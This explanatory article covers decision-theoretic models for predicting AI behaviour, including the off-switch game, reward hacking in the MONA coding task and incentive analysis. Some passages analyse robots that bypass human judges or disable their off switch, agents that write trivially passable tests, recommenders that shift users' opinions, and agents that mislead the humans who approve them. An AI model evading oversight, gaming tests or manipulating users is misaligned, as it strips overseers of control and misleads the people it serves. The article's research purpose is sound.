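# Modelling AI systems as expected-utility maximizers: what an objective function predicts about behaviour

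## What it means to model a system as an expected-utility maximizer

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility, or behaves as if it did. Utility measures how strongly the agent favours a result. The idea began as an account of human choice under uncertainty. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, while a pauper could not, because an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has plenty. Economists have since used the theory to explain the demand for insurance, for example. AI researchers use it both to design agents and to predict what existing AI systems will do. Prediction is harder because the predictor has to work out what a trained system favours.

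### The parts of the model

An outcome is a result the agent can care about, described in as much detail as the modeller chooses. A preference compares two outcomes. *Preferences and Utility*, an online textbook chapter at artint.info, defines an agent as weakly preferring A to B if A is at least as desirable to it as B. The agent is indifferent if it also weakly prefers B to A, and otherwise it strictly prefers A.

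Preferences are transitive if an agent that weakly prefers A to B, and B to C, also weakly prefers A to C. The expected-utility model requires this property. If an agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can represent its preferences, because the utility of A would have to be greater than itself.

An agent rarely controls exactly which outcome it gets, so it chooses between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Its beliefs are the probabilities it assigns to outcomes given each action. Its utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The scale is defined using lotteries. If the best outcome has utility 100 and the worst has 0, an outcome has utility 35 when the agent is indifferent between getting it for certain and a lottery with a 35% chance of the best outcome and a 65% chance of the worst. Such numbers exist only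 if the agent's preferences obey certain axioms, including transitivity.

Beliefs and utilities combine in one formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives in essentially this form:

EU(a) = sum over outcomes o of P(o given a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, P(o given a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes that action, and U(o) is the utility of o. The modeller calculates EU for every available action and predicts that the agent will take the one with the highest EU.

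### A robot, a staircase and two routes

*One-Off Decisions*, on artint.info, gives a worked example of a delivery robot going to a mail room. The short route is quick, but the robot may slip and fall down the stairs. The long route is slow but nearly safe. The utilities are as follows.

| Route | Utility if the robot has an accident | Utility if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 100 |
| Long | 0 | 80 |

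Suppose the robot's beliefs put the chance of an accident at 20% on the short route and 1% on the long one. Then:

EU(short) = 0.20 × 3 + 0.80 × 100 = 80.6

EU(long) = 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 80 = 79.2

The model narrowly predicts the short route. If the believed risk on that route rises from 20% to 25% and the utilities stay the same, its expected utility drops to 75.75. The long route's stays at 79.2, so the model now predicts the long route. The prediction changes at a believed risk p of about 21.4%, where 100 − 97p equals 79.2.

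The prediction depends on the risk the robot believes it faces, whether or not that belief is accurate. If the true risk is 20% and the robot believes it is 25%, it will still take the detour, and by the true odds it gives up 1.4 points of expected utility. This robot has the same utility function as the robot on the stairs, but someone watching the detour could easily conclude, wrongly, that it gives little weight to speed.

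The list of available actions matters just as much. In the textbook's full version, the robot can also wear pads, which make a fall less damaging but add weight. With pads, the short route has utility 35 after an accident and 95 without one. If the robot believes the chance of an accident is 25%, the short route with pads has an expected utility of 80, compared with 79.2 for the long route without pads and 74.55 with them. So a robot that would otherwise take the long route takes the short one when pads are available, even though its utilities and beliefs are the same.

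Predicting the robot's choice also requires knowing how much it values each outcome, not just the order in which it ranks them. If the utility of a slow, safe arrival rises from 80 to 82, the ranking of the four outcomes stays the same, but the expected utility of the long route rises to 81.18, and the robot chooses that route even at the original 20% risk.

An objective such as "deliver the mail quickly and don't get damaged" predicts nothing on its own. According to artint.info's *Planning with Uncertainty*, a decision depends on the actions available, what the agent believes and observes, and its preferences. If any of these is missing, the calculation can't be done. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the danger with a pizza drone that has a friendly goal but sets the pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. An engineer who inspected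 only the drone's utility function would find nothing wrong.

The robot in the example chooses once, but most systems act many times and observe things in between. To model them, we need a policy, which is a rule for what the agent does in every situation it could meet. In Levine's version, the policy takes in the history, everything the agent has observed and done so far, and returns the next action or a probability for each possible action. The agent also has a world-model, its account of how the world produces observations and responds to actions. For any policy, the world-model assigns a probability to each complete course of events, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility. The formula is the same as before, with policies in place of single actions and whole courses of events in place of outcomes.

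### Computing, behaving as if, and ought

People who call a system an expected-utility maximizer can mean that it computes expected utilities internally, that it behaves as if it did, or that it ought to. One of these claims can easily be true when another is false.

Suppose one version of the delivery robot runs the multiplication and addition above, while another just follows a stored instruction to take the short route. At a believed risk of 20%, both take the short route, and the as-if claim is true of both. Then a cleaner mops the stairs, and both robots register the extra danger. The first switches to the long route once its risk estimate passes 21.4%, but the second still takes the short route. An as-if claim therefore needs a stated range of situations, and it is nearly worthless if it holds in only one.

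In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2016) reports that philosophers typically treat utilities and degrees of belief as psychologically real, while economists typically treat them as mere representations of an agent's preferences. Okasha argues that the psychological reading is better for describing agents, but that normative work cannot do without the economists' reading. The two robots suggest one reason why a predictor might care how a system works internally. If the system does compute something like expected utility, there is more reason to expect the model to keep fitting its behaviour when circumstances change.

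The "ought" claim is about rationality, and it does not require anyone to calculate expected utilities. Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that expected utility theory could be a good standard for judging actions and still be bad advice, if most agents estimate expected utilities poorly and do better with simple rules of thumb.

People do not always choose as if they were maximizing expected utility, even if they ought to. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, described on artint.info, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were "200 people will be saved" and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% took the certain option. When the same certain option read "400 people will die", only 22% took it. No single utility function over the numbers of people who live and die produces both results. The theory fails to predict these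 choices, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this does not settle how people should choose.

Philosophers also dispute whether agents ought to maximize expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four main challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that no common scale can compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Even someone who rejects all four challenges needs a reason to think that an AI system will choose as it ought to before using the theory to predict its behaviour.

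### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) gives a well-known philosophical defence of the as-if claim. It describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to the thing's physical make-up. From the design stance, one ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. When even the design is inaccessible, one can take the intentional stance. One treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

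In the classic example, a chess computer's opponent expects it to leave a knight alone because taking the knight would lose a rook. The opponent can predict this without knowing the computer's code. Expected-utility modelling uses the same strategy but represents beliefs as probabilities and desires as utilities.

Dennett also offers a rule for deciding which beliefs to attribute to a system. We start with every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available, and we attribute a false belief only when we can explain specifically where it came from. This is a sensible default for AI systems too, but the pizza drone example shows that someone has to look for those explanations.

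An obvious worry is that the strategy works on everything. Dennett gives the example of a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would not move, and the lectern doesn't. But the lectern doesn't qualify as such an agent, because everyone already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to match, so the attribution added no predictive power. With a chess computer, the attribution adds a great deal, even when it can't single out one move, because it narrows the many legal moves in a typical position to those with any merit, which Dennett estimates at perhaps half a dozen.

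This makes the as-if claim testable, because anyone can adopt the stance, but how well the resulting predictions turn out is an objective fact. Dennett also holds that anything reliably predictable in this way is a believer in the fullest sense, but a modeller who only wants predictions need not accept this. The forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* concludes that, in AI safety, people should ask how much sense it makes to consider a particular system an agent, given the available information, instead of debating whether future systems will "be agents".

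### Training objectives are something else

A training objective is the score that training pushes a system to raise. In reinforcement learning, the dominant technique for training AI agents, a numerical reward scores the agent's actions. The U in the formula summarizes how the system chooses now, so it may differ from the reward used to train the system. Levine warns that a system trained on a reward often does not adopt it as its effective utility function, especially when the system is used in conditions that differ from those in training.

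Suppose engineers reward a robot for reaching the mail room, which has the only green door in the building throughout training. A robot that heads for green doors earns full reward, so a utility function that ranks the mail room highest and one that ranks green doors highest fit the training record equally well. If the mail room then moves behind a brown door, the two functions predict that the robot will go to different places.

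AI systems can also acquire goals after training. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents began hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Levine notes that the goal came from another AI agent, not a human. Someone who knew only the training objective could not have predicted that goal.

### Why anyone wants this model for AI

Testers cannot put an AI system through every situation it will meet, and some situations are too dangerous or too rare to stage. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) states that if a system behaves as if it has a certain goal or belief, an observer can make reasonable predictions about its behaviour in novel situations, including those where comprehensive safety testing is not feasible. If the utility function and beliefs attributed to the system are right, they can predict what it will do in situations that the record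 of its past behaviour does not cover.

The same paper shows that predicting an AI's choices can require knowing its beliefs as well as its objective. A medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, to get the highest average score for its patients. In the setting where people have observed it, A averages 0.4 and B averages 0.6, and the AI has learned these effects correctly. Doctors then want to use it on patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world-models that agree on every observation so far. In the first, the new patients average 0.2 on A and 0.8 on B. In the second, they average 0.8 on A and 0.4 on B. An AI with the first world-model prescribes B and an AI with the second prescribes A, and the doctors can't tell from past observations which AI they have.

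That result already assumes that the utility is known and that the AI maximizes it perfectly. But observed behaviour is sometimes enough to rule out an action in a new setting, and Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when. Roughly, this is easier when the condition that the change imposes, here the fixed blood pressure, was already common where people observed the system.

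## Calculating what an agent will do from its utility function and beliefs

The calculation that picked a route for the delivery robot works for any decision small enough to write down. The modeller should:

1. List the actions open to the agent, including waiting, asking someone and doing nothing.
2. List the outcomes each action could lead to, with the agent's utility for each.
3. Write down the probability that the agent assigns to each outcome, given each action.
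4. Calculate the expected utility of each action.
5. Predict the action with the highest expected utility.
6. Change the inputs one at a time and find the point where the prediction changes.

Step 3 requires the agent's probabilities, but a modeller can easily write down their own instead. A modeller who had a correct map and made this mistake with the pizza drone would predict a safe delivery.

The modeller can use step 6 to judge how accurate step 3 has to be. The delivery robot believed the short route carried a 20% risk, and its choice changed at 21.4%, so predicting that choice required a precise estimate of its belief. A rough guess would have been enough if the choice had changed only at 60%.

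### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses this kind of calculation to study when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but it isn't sure whether the action it is considering would be good or bad. It can act straight away and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which has a utility of 0. Or it can defer, by telling the human what it intends to do and letting the human decide whether it goes ahead.

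Suppose that the action is worth +10 to the human if it is good and −15 if it is bad, and that the robot is 60% confident that it is good. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the game in a similar way, with one probability that the action is the right one and another that the human chooses rationally. A perfect judge approves every good action and blocks every bad one, so:

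EU(act) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−15) = 0

EU(defer to a perfect judge) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A judge who is right 80% of the time blocks some good actions and lets some bad ones through:

EU(defer to the 80% judge) = 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−15) = 3.6

The robot defers to either judge. If its confidence rises to 95%, the totals change as follows.

| Option | Robot 60% confident | Robot 95% confident |
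|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 8.75 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to the 80% judge | 3.6 | 7.45 |

The robot still defers to a perfect judge, but it now bypasses the 80% judge. Its utilities haven't changed, and the judge is as good as before.

The effect of a veto has changed. At these stakes, acting breaks even when the robot is 60% confident. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a robot that starts at 95% would still be 83% confident after a veto from the 80% judge. It would act anyway, so it gains nothing by asking. The prediction changes at a starting confidence of about 86%, where a veto would lower the robot's confidence to exactly 60%. Below about 27%, even an approval would leave the robot under 60%, so it switches itself off without asking.

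So a modeller who knows only that the robot's confidence is between 40% and 80% can predict that it will defer, but the narrower range of 80% to 90% isn't enough to predict what it will do.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. In this example, the advantage of deferring is the smaller of what the robot expects to gain by letting good actions through and what it expects to lose by letting bad ones through. That is 6 points at 60% confidence but only 0.75 at 95%.

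The theorem depends on the human's decision reflecting whether the action is good. If the human instead pressed the switch at random one time in five, a robot 95% confident that the action is good would have an expected utility of 7 from deferring and 8.75 from acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare being switched off at random to a lightning strike. They also give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Most people would want the car to ignore its passenger, so it should not offer the toddler a big red off switch.

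Whether a robot defers to a human judge also depends on which kind of mistake the judge tends to make. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives the human one probability of judging correctly when the action is good and another when it is bad. Suppose a lenient judge approves every good action and half the bad ones, while a strict judge blocks every bad action and half the good ones. If the robot is 60% confident that its action is good, deferring to either judge has an expected utility of 3. At 95% confidence, deferring has an expected utility of 9.125 with the lenient judge and 4.75 with the strict one, compared with 8.75 for acting alone. The robot therefore defers to the lenient judge but bypasses the strict one, even though the strict judge would block every bad action.

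All of this assumes that the human knows whether the action is good, or at least has a fixed chance of getting it right. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files with an AI assistant's help. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

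| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version running | +3 | −5 |
| New version running | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best reply is to refuse on the old version, where the code does harm on average, and agree on the new one, for an average of 1 point. If the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average is 1.75. So an assistant that wants exactly what the human wants, and knows the human is perfectly rational, will still sometimes act without asking. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less often. To predict what this assistant will do, the modeller has to specify what the assistant believes the human knows.

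### Sequences of decisions

Most agents make many decisions in a row. The usual model gives the agent a reward at each step and adds up the rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. These rewards are part of the agent's own utility function, not the rewards used to train it. An agent's utility could also depend on its whole history in ways that a discounted sum can't represent.

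The difficulty is that the value of a choice today depends on what the agent will choose tomorrow. The Bellman equation deals with this by assigning a value V(s) to each state s, meaning each situation the agent could be in:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × sum over next states s′ of P(s′ given s and a) × V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and P represents the agent's beliefs about which state will follow. If the task has a last step, the modeller can start there, where there is no future to consider, and work backwards.

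*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes a coding task in which a language model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. The model can cheat by writing tests that all have the same correct answer, because a program that always prints that answer will then pass.

In this invented example, varied tests earn a reward of 5, same-answer tests earn 4, and code that passes earns 10. The agent believes that a genuine solution has a 50% chance of passing either set of tests, and that the trivial program is certain to pass the same-answer tests and fail the varied ones.

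At the coding step, an agent that has written varied tests expects 5 from a genuine solution and 0 from the trivial program, so its position is worth 5. An agent that has written same-answer tests expects 5 from a genuine solution and 10 from the trivial program, so its position is worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the choice of tests then works out as:

Varied tests: 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5

Same-answer tests: 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13

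The model predicts that the agent will write same-answer tests and then the trivial program. The prediction changes at γ = 0.2. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the immediate reward, so it writes varied tests, which earn 5 instead of 4.

Farquhar and colleagues trained language models on the real version of this task. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards an early step for what it makes possible later, produced models that wrote tests they could trivially pass. Models trained to optimize one step at a time didn't do this, and although they earned less of the measured reward, their code did much better on high-quality held-out tests. Both results are in the direction the calculation predicts. Farquhar and colleagues warn, though, that optimizing one step at a time only removes the incentive to cheat over several steps, and a model could still do so for other reasons.

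In a sequence of decisions, an agent may also take an action for what it will learn. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) defines an action's value as its immediate utility plus the discounted value of the information it brings, assuming the agent will make the best use of that information. For example, deferring in the off-switch game has no immediate utility, and all its value comes from the human's answer. A delay in that answer can therefore change the prediction. If the answer arrives one step later and γ is 0.9, deferring to a perfect judge at 95% confidence is worth 8.55 instead of 9.5, so the robot acts alone, which is worth 8.75.

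Often the agent can't see which state it is in, so it has to choose actions based on its beliefs about the state. Levine describes how an ideal agent updates those beliefs. After each action, it uses its model of the world to predict the resulting state, then corrects that prediction by Bayes's rule when the next observation arrives. To predict the agent's tenth action, a modeller therefore has to track what the agent will have seen by then.

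### Causal influence diagrams

Sometimes a modeller knows what affects what but has no numbers to put into the formula. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show what a modeller can then infer from a graph alone. Their causal influence diagrams have three kinds of node: decisions, utilities, and everything else that matters, including chance events. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. An arrow into a decision means that the agent observes whatever the arrow comes from before it chooses.

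Take a system that picks posts for a user and wants as many clicks as possible. Its choice of posts affects clicks directly. The posts also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks:

posts → user's opinions → clicks

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can have a reason to influence something, as a means to its goal, exactly when a path of arrows runs from its decision through that thing to its utility. Such a path exists here, so the system can have a reason to change the user's opinions. For instance, perhaps a more emotional user's clicks are easier to predict, and the system can get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong feelings.

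The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The user's later opinions would then have no effect on the reward. The posts may still change those opinions, but only as a side effect.

We can also use the graph to work out what the agent has a reason to observe. It has a reason to observe something if doing so could give it information about its utility that it doesn't already have. In another example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and later grades. Gender affects none of these. The predictor sees each applicant's school and gender, and it has a reason to use the school but not the gender. Because race affects the school, a predictor that uses the school will also respond to race, even though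 its inputs don't include race. Hiding the school from the predictor removes its incentive to respond to race.

In each case, a missing path rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are, but a path that is present shows only that some set of numbers would produce the incentive, and the actual numbers might not. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't compare the strength of two incentives, that it requires the causal relationships to be known, and that it works poorly when those relationships change over time.

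The off-switch game shows the limits of a causal diagram. In the diagram, the robot's decision affects whether the human gets a say, which affects whether the action goes ahead, which affects the human's welfare. The robot can therefore have a reason to influence whether the human gets a say. But whether it prefers to let the human decide depends on numbers that the diagram leaves out. If the human judges correctly 80% of the time, a robot that is 60% confident in its action prefers to let the human decide, while one that is 95% confident does not.

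Even a diagram without numbers can rule out many incentives in a long sequence of decisions. Farquhar and colleagues use such a diagram to show that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can have a reason to control every later state and reward. An agent optimized one step at a time has no reason to control anything beyond the current step. But if part of its current reward is a human's approval, it can still have a reason to mislead that human.

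### Choices with some randomness

The rule "pick the highest" treats a lead of 1 point in the same way as a lead of 50. Real systems often vary their choices, especially between options of similar value. The most common way to model this is softmax, which turns expected utilities into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(EU(a) / T) / sum over all actions b of exp(EU(b) / T)

The number T, often called the temperature, sets how random the choices are. The agent almost always takes the best action when T is near zero and picks almost at random when T is very large. The delivery robot's short route led by 1.4 points, so softmax predicts that the robot will take it 80% of the time if T is 1 and 53% of the time if T is 10.

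With T = 2, the off-switch game with the 80% judge comes out like this:

| Option | Robot 60% confident | Robot 95% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 12% | 65% |
| Switch off | 12% | 1% |
| Defer to the 80% judge | 75% | 34% |

At 60% confidence, the robot always defers under the strict rule but bypasses the human about one time in eight under softmax. Anyone deciding whether to deploy it would therefore want to know whether its choices are noisy, even when the most likely choice is clear.

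Softmax can also describe the human. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, the human makes more mistakes when less is at stake. They divide the utilities by a noise parameter β, so a large β means a nearly random human. With β = 10, the human approves an action worth +10 about 73% of the time and one worth −15 about 18% of the time. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, multiply by β instead, so a large β means a nearly perfect chooser.

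Multiplying every utility by 10 doesn't change what the strict rule predicts, but under softmax it makes the agent far more decisive unless T is also multiplied by 10. Softmax predictions also depend on how the modeller lists the actions. If the robot at 60% confidence can ask the human by email or by chat, and the modeller lists these as two actions, the predicted chance of deferring rises from 75% to 86%, although the robot's situation is essentially the same.

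*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats softmax as one of a family of nearly rational choice rules. Another rule in the family describes an agent that weighs expected utility against a penalty for departing from its default behaviour. This rule may suit language models better, since developers often train them to score well without straying too far from an earlier version of the model. Under this rule, an action that the earlier version almost never took stays unlikely unless its expected utility is much higher than that of the alternatives.

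### How predictions go wrong

Ties are the simplest problem. If no human is available and the robot is 60% confident, acting and switching off both score exactly 0, so the model can't predict which the robot will choose. The choice may depend on something outside the model, such as the order in which the software checks its options. Near-ties are more common and almost as hard to predict, because a small error in any input can reverse the ranking. For agents that only roughly maximize utility, Bellot and colleagues suggest ruling out an action only if another beats it by more than a chosen margin. With a margin of 2 points and a human who judges correctly 80% of the time, the modeller can rule out everything except deferring at 60% confidence. At 95%, acting leads deferring by only 1.3 points, so the modeller can rule out only switching off.

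Omitting an action can be worse, because checking the other numbers won't reveal the mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in their game the human is the robot's only source of information about the objective. With another source, the robot might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Suppose it has a free test that is right 90% of the time. At 60% confidence, this plan scores 4.8, compared with 3.6 for deferring to a judge who is right 80% of the time. A modeller who listed only the original options would wrongly predict that the robot submits to oversight, when it would in fact disable its switch. Modellers are likely to make this mistake more often with capable systems, which can find options the modeller didn't think of.

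The modeller may also be wrong about the agent's beliefs. If the agent is a language model, the modeller can ask it what it believes. Yamin and colleagues tested whether such answers can be trusted, using four medical diagnosis tasks and three models from 2025: GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability captured everything the model knew about the patient, the decision should have added no information about the true diagnosis. The decision did add information in all 16 combinations of task and model setting.

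The stated probabilities usually left out only a modest amount of information. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of about 5% or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. In most of the combinations, the models' choices also shifted in a consistent direction as their stated probabilities rose. So for the stronger models, a stated probability is a reasonable input for step 3, though it will probably leave out some information.

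An agent's stated beliefs can be the right ones to use for predicting its actions even when they are inaccurate. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) had language models play card games in which the correct probabilities can be calculated, assuming that everyone plays an equilibrium strategy. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap), the models' stated beliefs were 0.25 to 0.29 away from the correct probabilities. Treating every possibility as equally likely would have scored about 0.34. Yet where their actions responded to the state of the game, the Qwen and Mistral models acted on their stated beliefs clearly more often than chance. A modeller who used the correct probabilities for those two models would have been using the wrong beliefs. For the third model, OLMo, the stated beliefs didn't help either, because its actions matched them slightly less often than chance.

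A system sometimes has a correct belief but doesn't act on it. Okcu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, move around a grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved in that direction. Three cases don't show how common this is, but no plausible utility function explains deliberately moving in a direction the system believes is blocked.

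Finally, the agent may be unable to do the calculation. Levine notes that the ideal agent has unlimited computing power, which it needs both to update its beliefs exactly and to search through every possible course of events. With four possible moves at each step, there are more than a trillion sequences of 20 moves. The Bellman equation greatly reduces the work when there are few states. Okcu and colleagues' grid has 142, so each step requires evaluating only 568 combinations of state and move. But a task such as running a company's computer network has far too many states for this, so any real agent must take shortcuts.

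Some of these shortcuts look just like preferences. In the coding example, an agent that can't work out what its tests will lead to behaves like one with γ = 0, and a modeller who sees it write varied tests might conclude that it doesn't care about later rewards. Giving the agent time to think can help distinguish the two explanations, since an agent that had only failed to look ahead may then switch to the same-answer tests. Okcu and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning can improve a model's choices. They estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its values from its moves, then measured how much value it lost with each move compared with the best one available given those beliefs. The model lost an average of 0.467 units when it had to move before reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning, even though the estimates of its beliefs about its position had become vaguer.

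## Choosing which outcomes the utility function ranks

The calculations so far used a given list of outcomes, such as accidents and safe deliveries for the robot. The modeller chooses that list, and the choice can decide whether the model predicts anything. Most patterns of behaviour fit no utility function over a few plain results, but every pattern fits some utility function over complete histories that include each action the agent takes, so the model then rules nothing out.

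### Shah's construction

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a short proof of that last point. He was answering a common argument for worrying about advanced AI, which held that a system much smarter than people would look to them like an expected-utility maximizer, and that such maximizers are dangerous. Shah replied that every system, including harmless ones, looks like an expected-utility maximizer.

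Suppose we know an agent's entire policy. We can then build a utility function for it as follows:

1. Take any history h and find the action that the policy takes after it.
2. Give that action a utility of 1 after that history.
3. Give every other action a utility of 0 after that history.
4. Do the same for all other histories, and add up the utilities over the whole run.

The agent's actual policy earns 1 at every step. No policy can earn more, so the agent maximizes this utility function, whatever the agent is like.

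One of Shah's examples is a robot that just twitches. The construction gives it a utility of 1 for each twitch it makes, but the robot isn't trying to twitch. It would do nothing to fix itself if it broke down, whereas a capable robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might seek repairs and spare parts.

A researcher who co-wrote *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) pointed out to Shah that the construction needs a correction. Suppose a robot's policy is to switch itself off at the first step, but to sweep the floor if it is still running after that. Switching off earns 1 point for following the policy and ends the run. If the robot stays on, it loses that point but earns 1 for each later step it spends sweeping, for a total of 9 points in a ten-step run. The utility function therefore wrongly predicts that the robot will stay on. The fix is to give the agent 0 at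 every step after it departs from the policy. Shah agreed and explained that the original version assumed runs that never end.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* had already used the corrected form to show that some reward function produces the behaviour people want. Let H be the set of all acceptable histories, and suppose the agent is rewarded every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H. If H isn't empty, an agent that maximizes this reward will behave acceptably. But nobody can write the reward down without already knowing which histories are acceptable. Shah's utility function has the same weakness for prediction, because writing it down requires knowing the policy, and anyone who knows the policy can predict the agent without the utility function.

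### How much a ranking rules out

We can count what is lost by ranking histories. Suppose an agent chooses between every pair of items on a list and is never indifferent. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible patterns of choice. A utility function over the items fits only the n! patterns that match a ranking, where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1.

| Items | Pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns that fit a ranking | Share that fit |
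|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 in 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | about 1 in 8.5 |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 9.7 million |

With an apple, a banana and a cherry, the only patterns of pairwise choices that fit no ranking are the two cycles, such as apple over banana, banana over cherry and cherry over apple. So if the agent takes the apple over the banana and the banana over the cherry, the model predicts that it will take the apple over the cherry. With ten items, nine choices are enough to predict the other 36 if they happen to compare each item with the next one down the ranking.

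Suppose instead that the outcomes are whole histories. The agent makes its three choices one after another, so there are eight possible records of what it chose, and each is a different outcome. If it chooses in a cycle, we can give that record a utility of 1 and the other seven 0. We can do the same for any other record, so all eight patterns fit the model, and it can't predict the third choice from the first two. With ten items, all 35 trillion patterns fit.

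A modeller who fixes the outcomes but can freely choose the agent's beliefs has the same problem. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider agents whose only aim is to succeed at least once. They prove that for every deterministic policy (one without randomness), some combination of goal and beliefs makes it the only optimal policy. The agent believes that doing anything else would make success permanently impossible. For example, a robot that drives in circles could be modelled as wanting to deliver the mail and believing that only circling will get it delivered. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such explanations will rarely if ever be useful, but their framework doesn't exclude them.

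### Ranking states instead of histories

An obvious repair is to rank only states, meaning snapshots of the world at a single moment. Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, examined this idea using a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller cares only about being in the best city, the three trips form a cycle that no utility function fits. If the traveller cares about whole journeys, going round in a circle may be exactly what they like. (Arguments about money pumps, which come later, start from loops like this one.)

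Ranking states restricts what the model can fit. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward. A Markov reward, the standard kind, depends on the current state and not on how the agent got there. For example, suppose a robot crosses two rooms in turn and should either keep left in both or keep right in both. If a Markov reward makes both policies optimal, then left and right must be equally good in each room, so keeping left in one room and right in the other is also optimal. The paper also provides efficient procedures that find a suitable reward when one exists and report when none does.

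But this restriction also excludes goals that people really have. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years. No single snapshot shows whether the author succeeded. Shah's example is a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note and having a false memory of the rest.

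Even a utility function over states can fit any behaviour if the modeller isn't careful. One that gives every state the same utility does so, since an agent may choose either of two equal options. Attributing strange enough beliefs to the agent has the same effect, as with the circling robot. An agent also never returns to exactly the same state, so choices that seem inconsistent may not be. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts one a second later seems inconsistent, but accepting the second leads to a state in which they have an ice cream and also remember refusing one. Likewise, the traveller who gets back to San Francisco is older than when they left.

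People normally ignore such details, but Ngo objects that coherence arguments don't justify this. Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and instead talk about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. A commenter suggested grouping histories that no person or other optimizing process is likely to tell apart. No one cares which exact sequence of twitches a robot performs, so a utility function over these groups couldn't single out the sequence that happened. Ngo replied that this relies on facts about which goals to expect, and that coherence arguments then add little. That is a fair objection to deriving an AI's behaviour from mathematics alone, but a modeller predicting a particular system can use whatever facts are available.

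### Fixing the resources first

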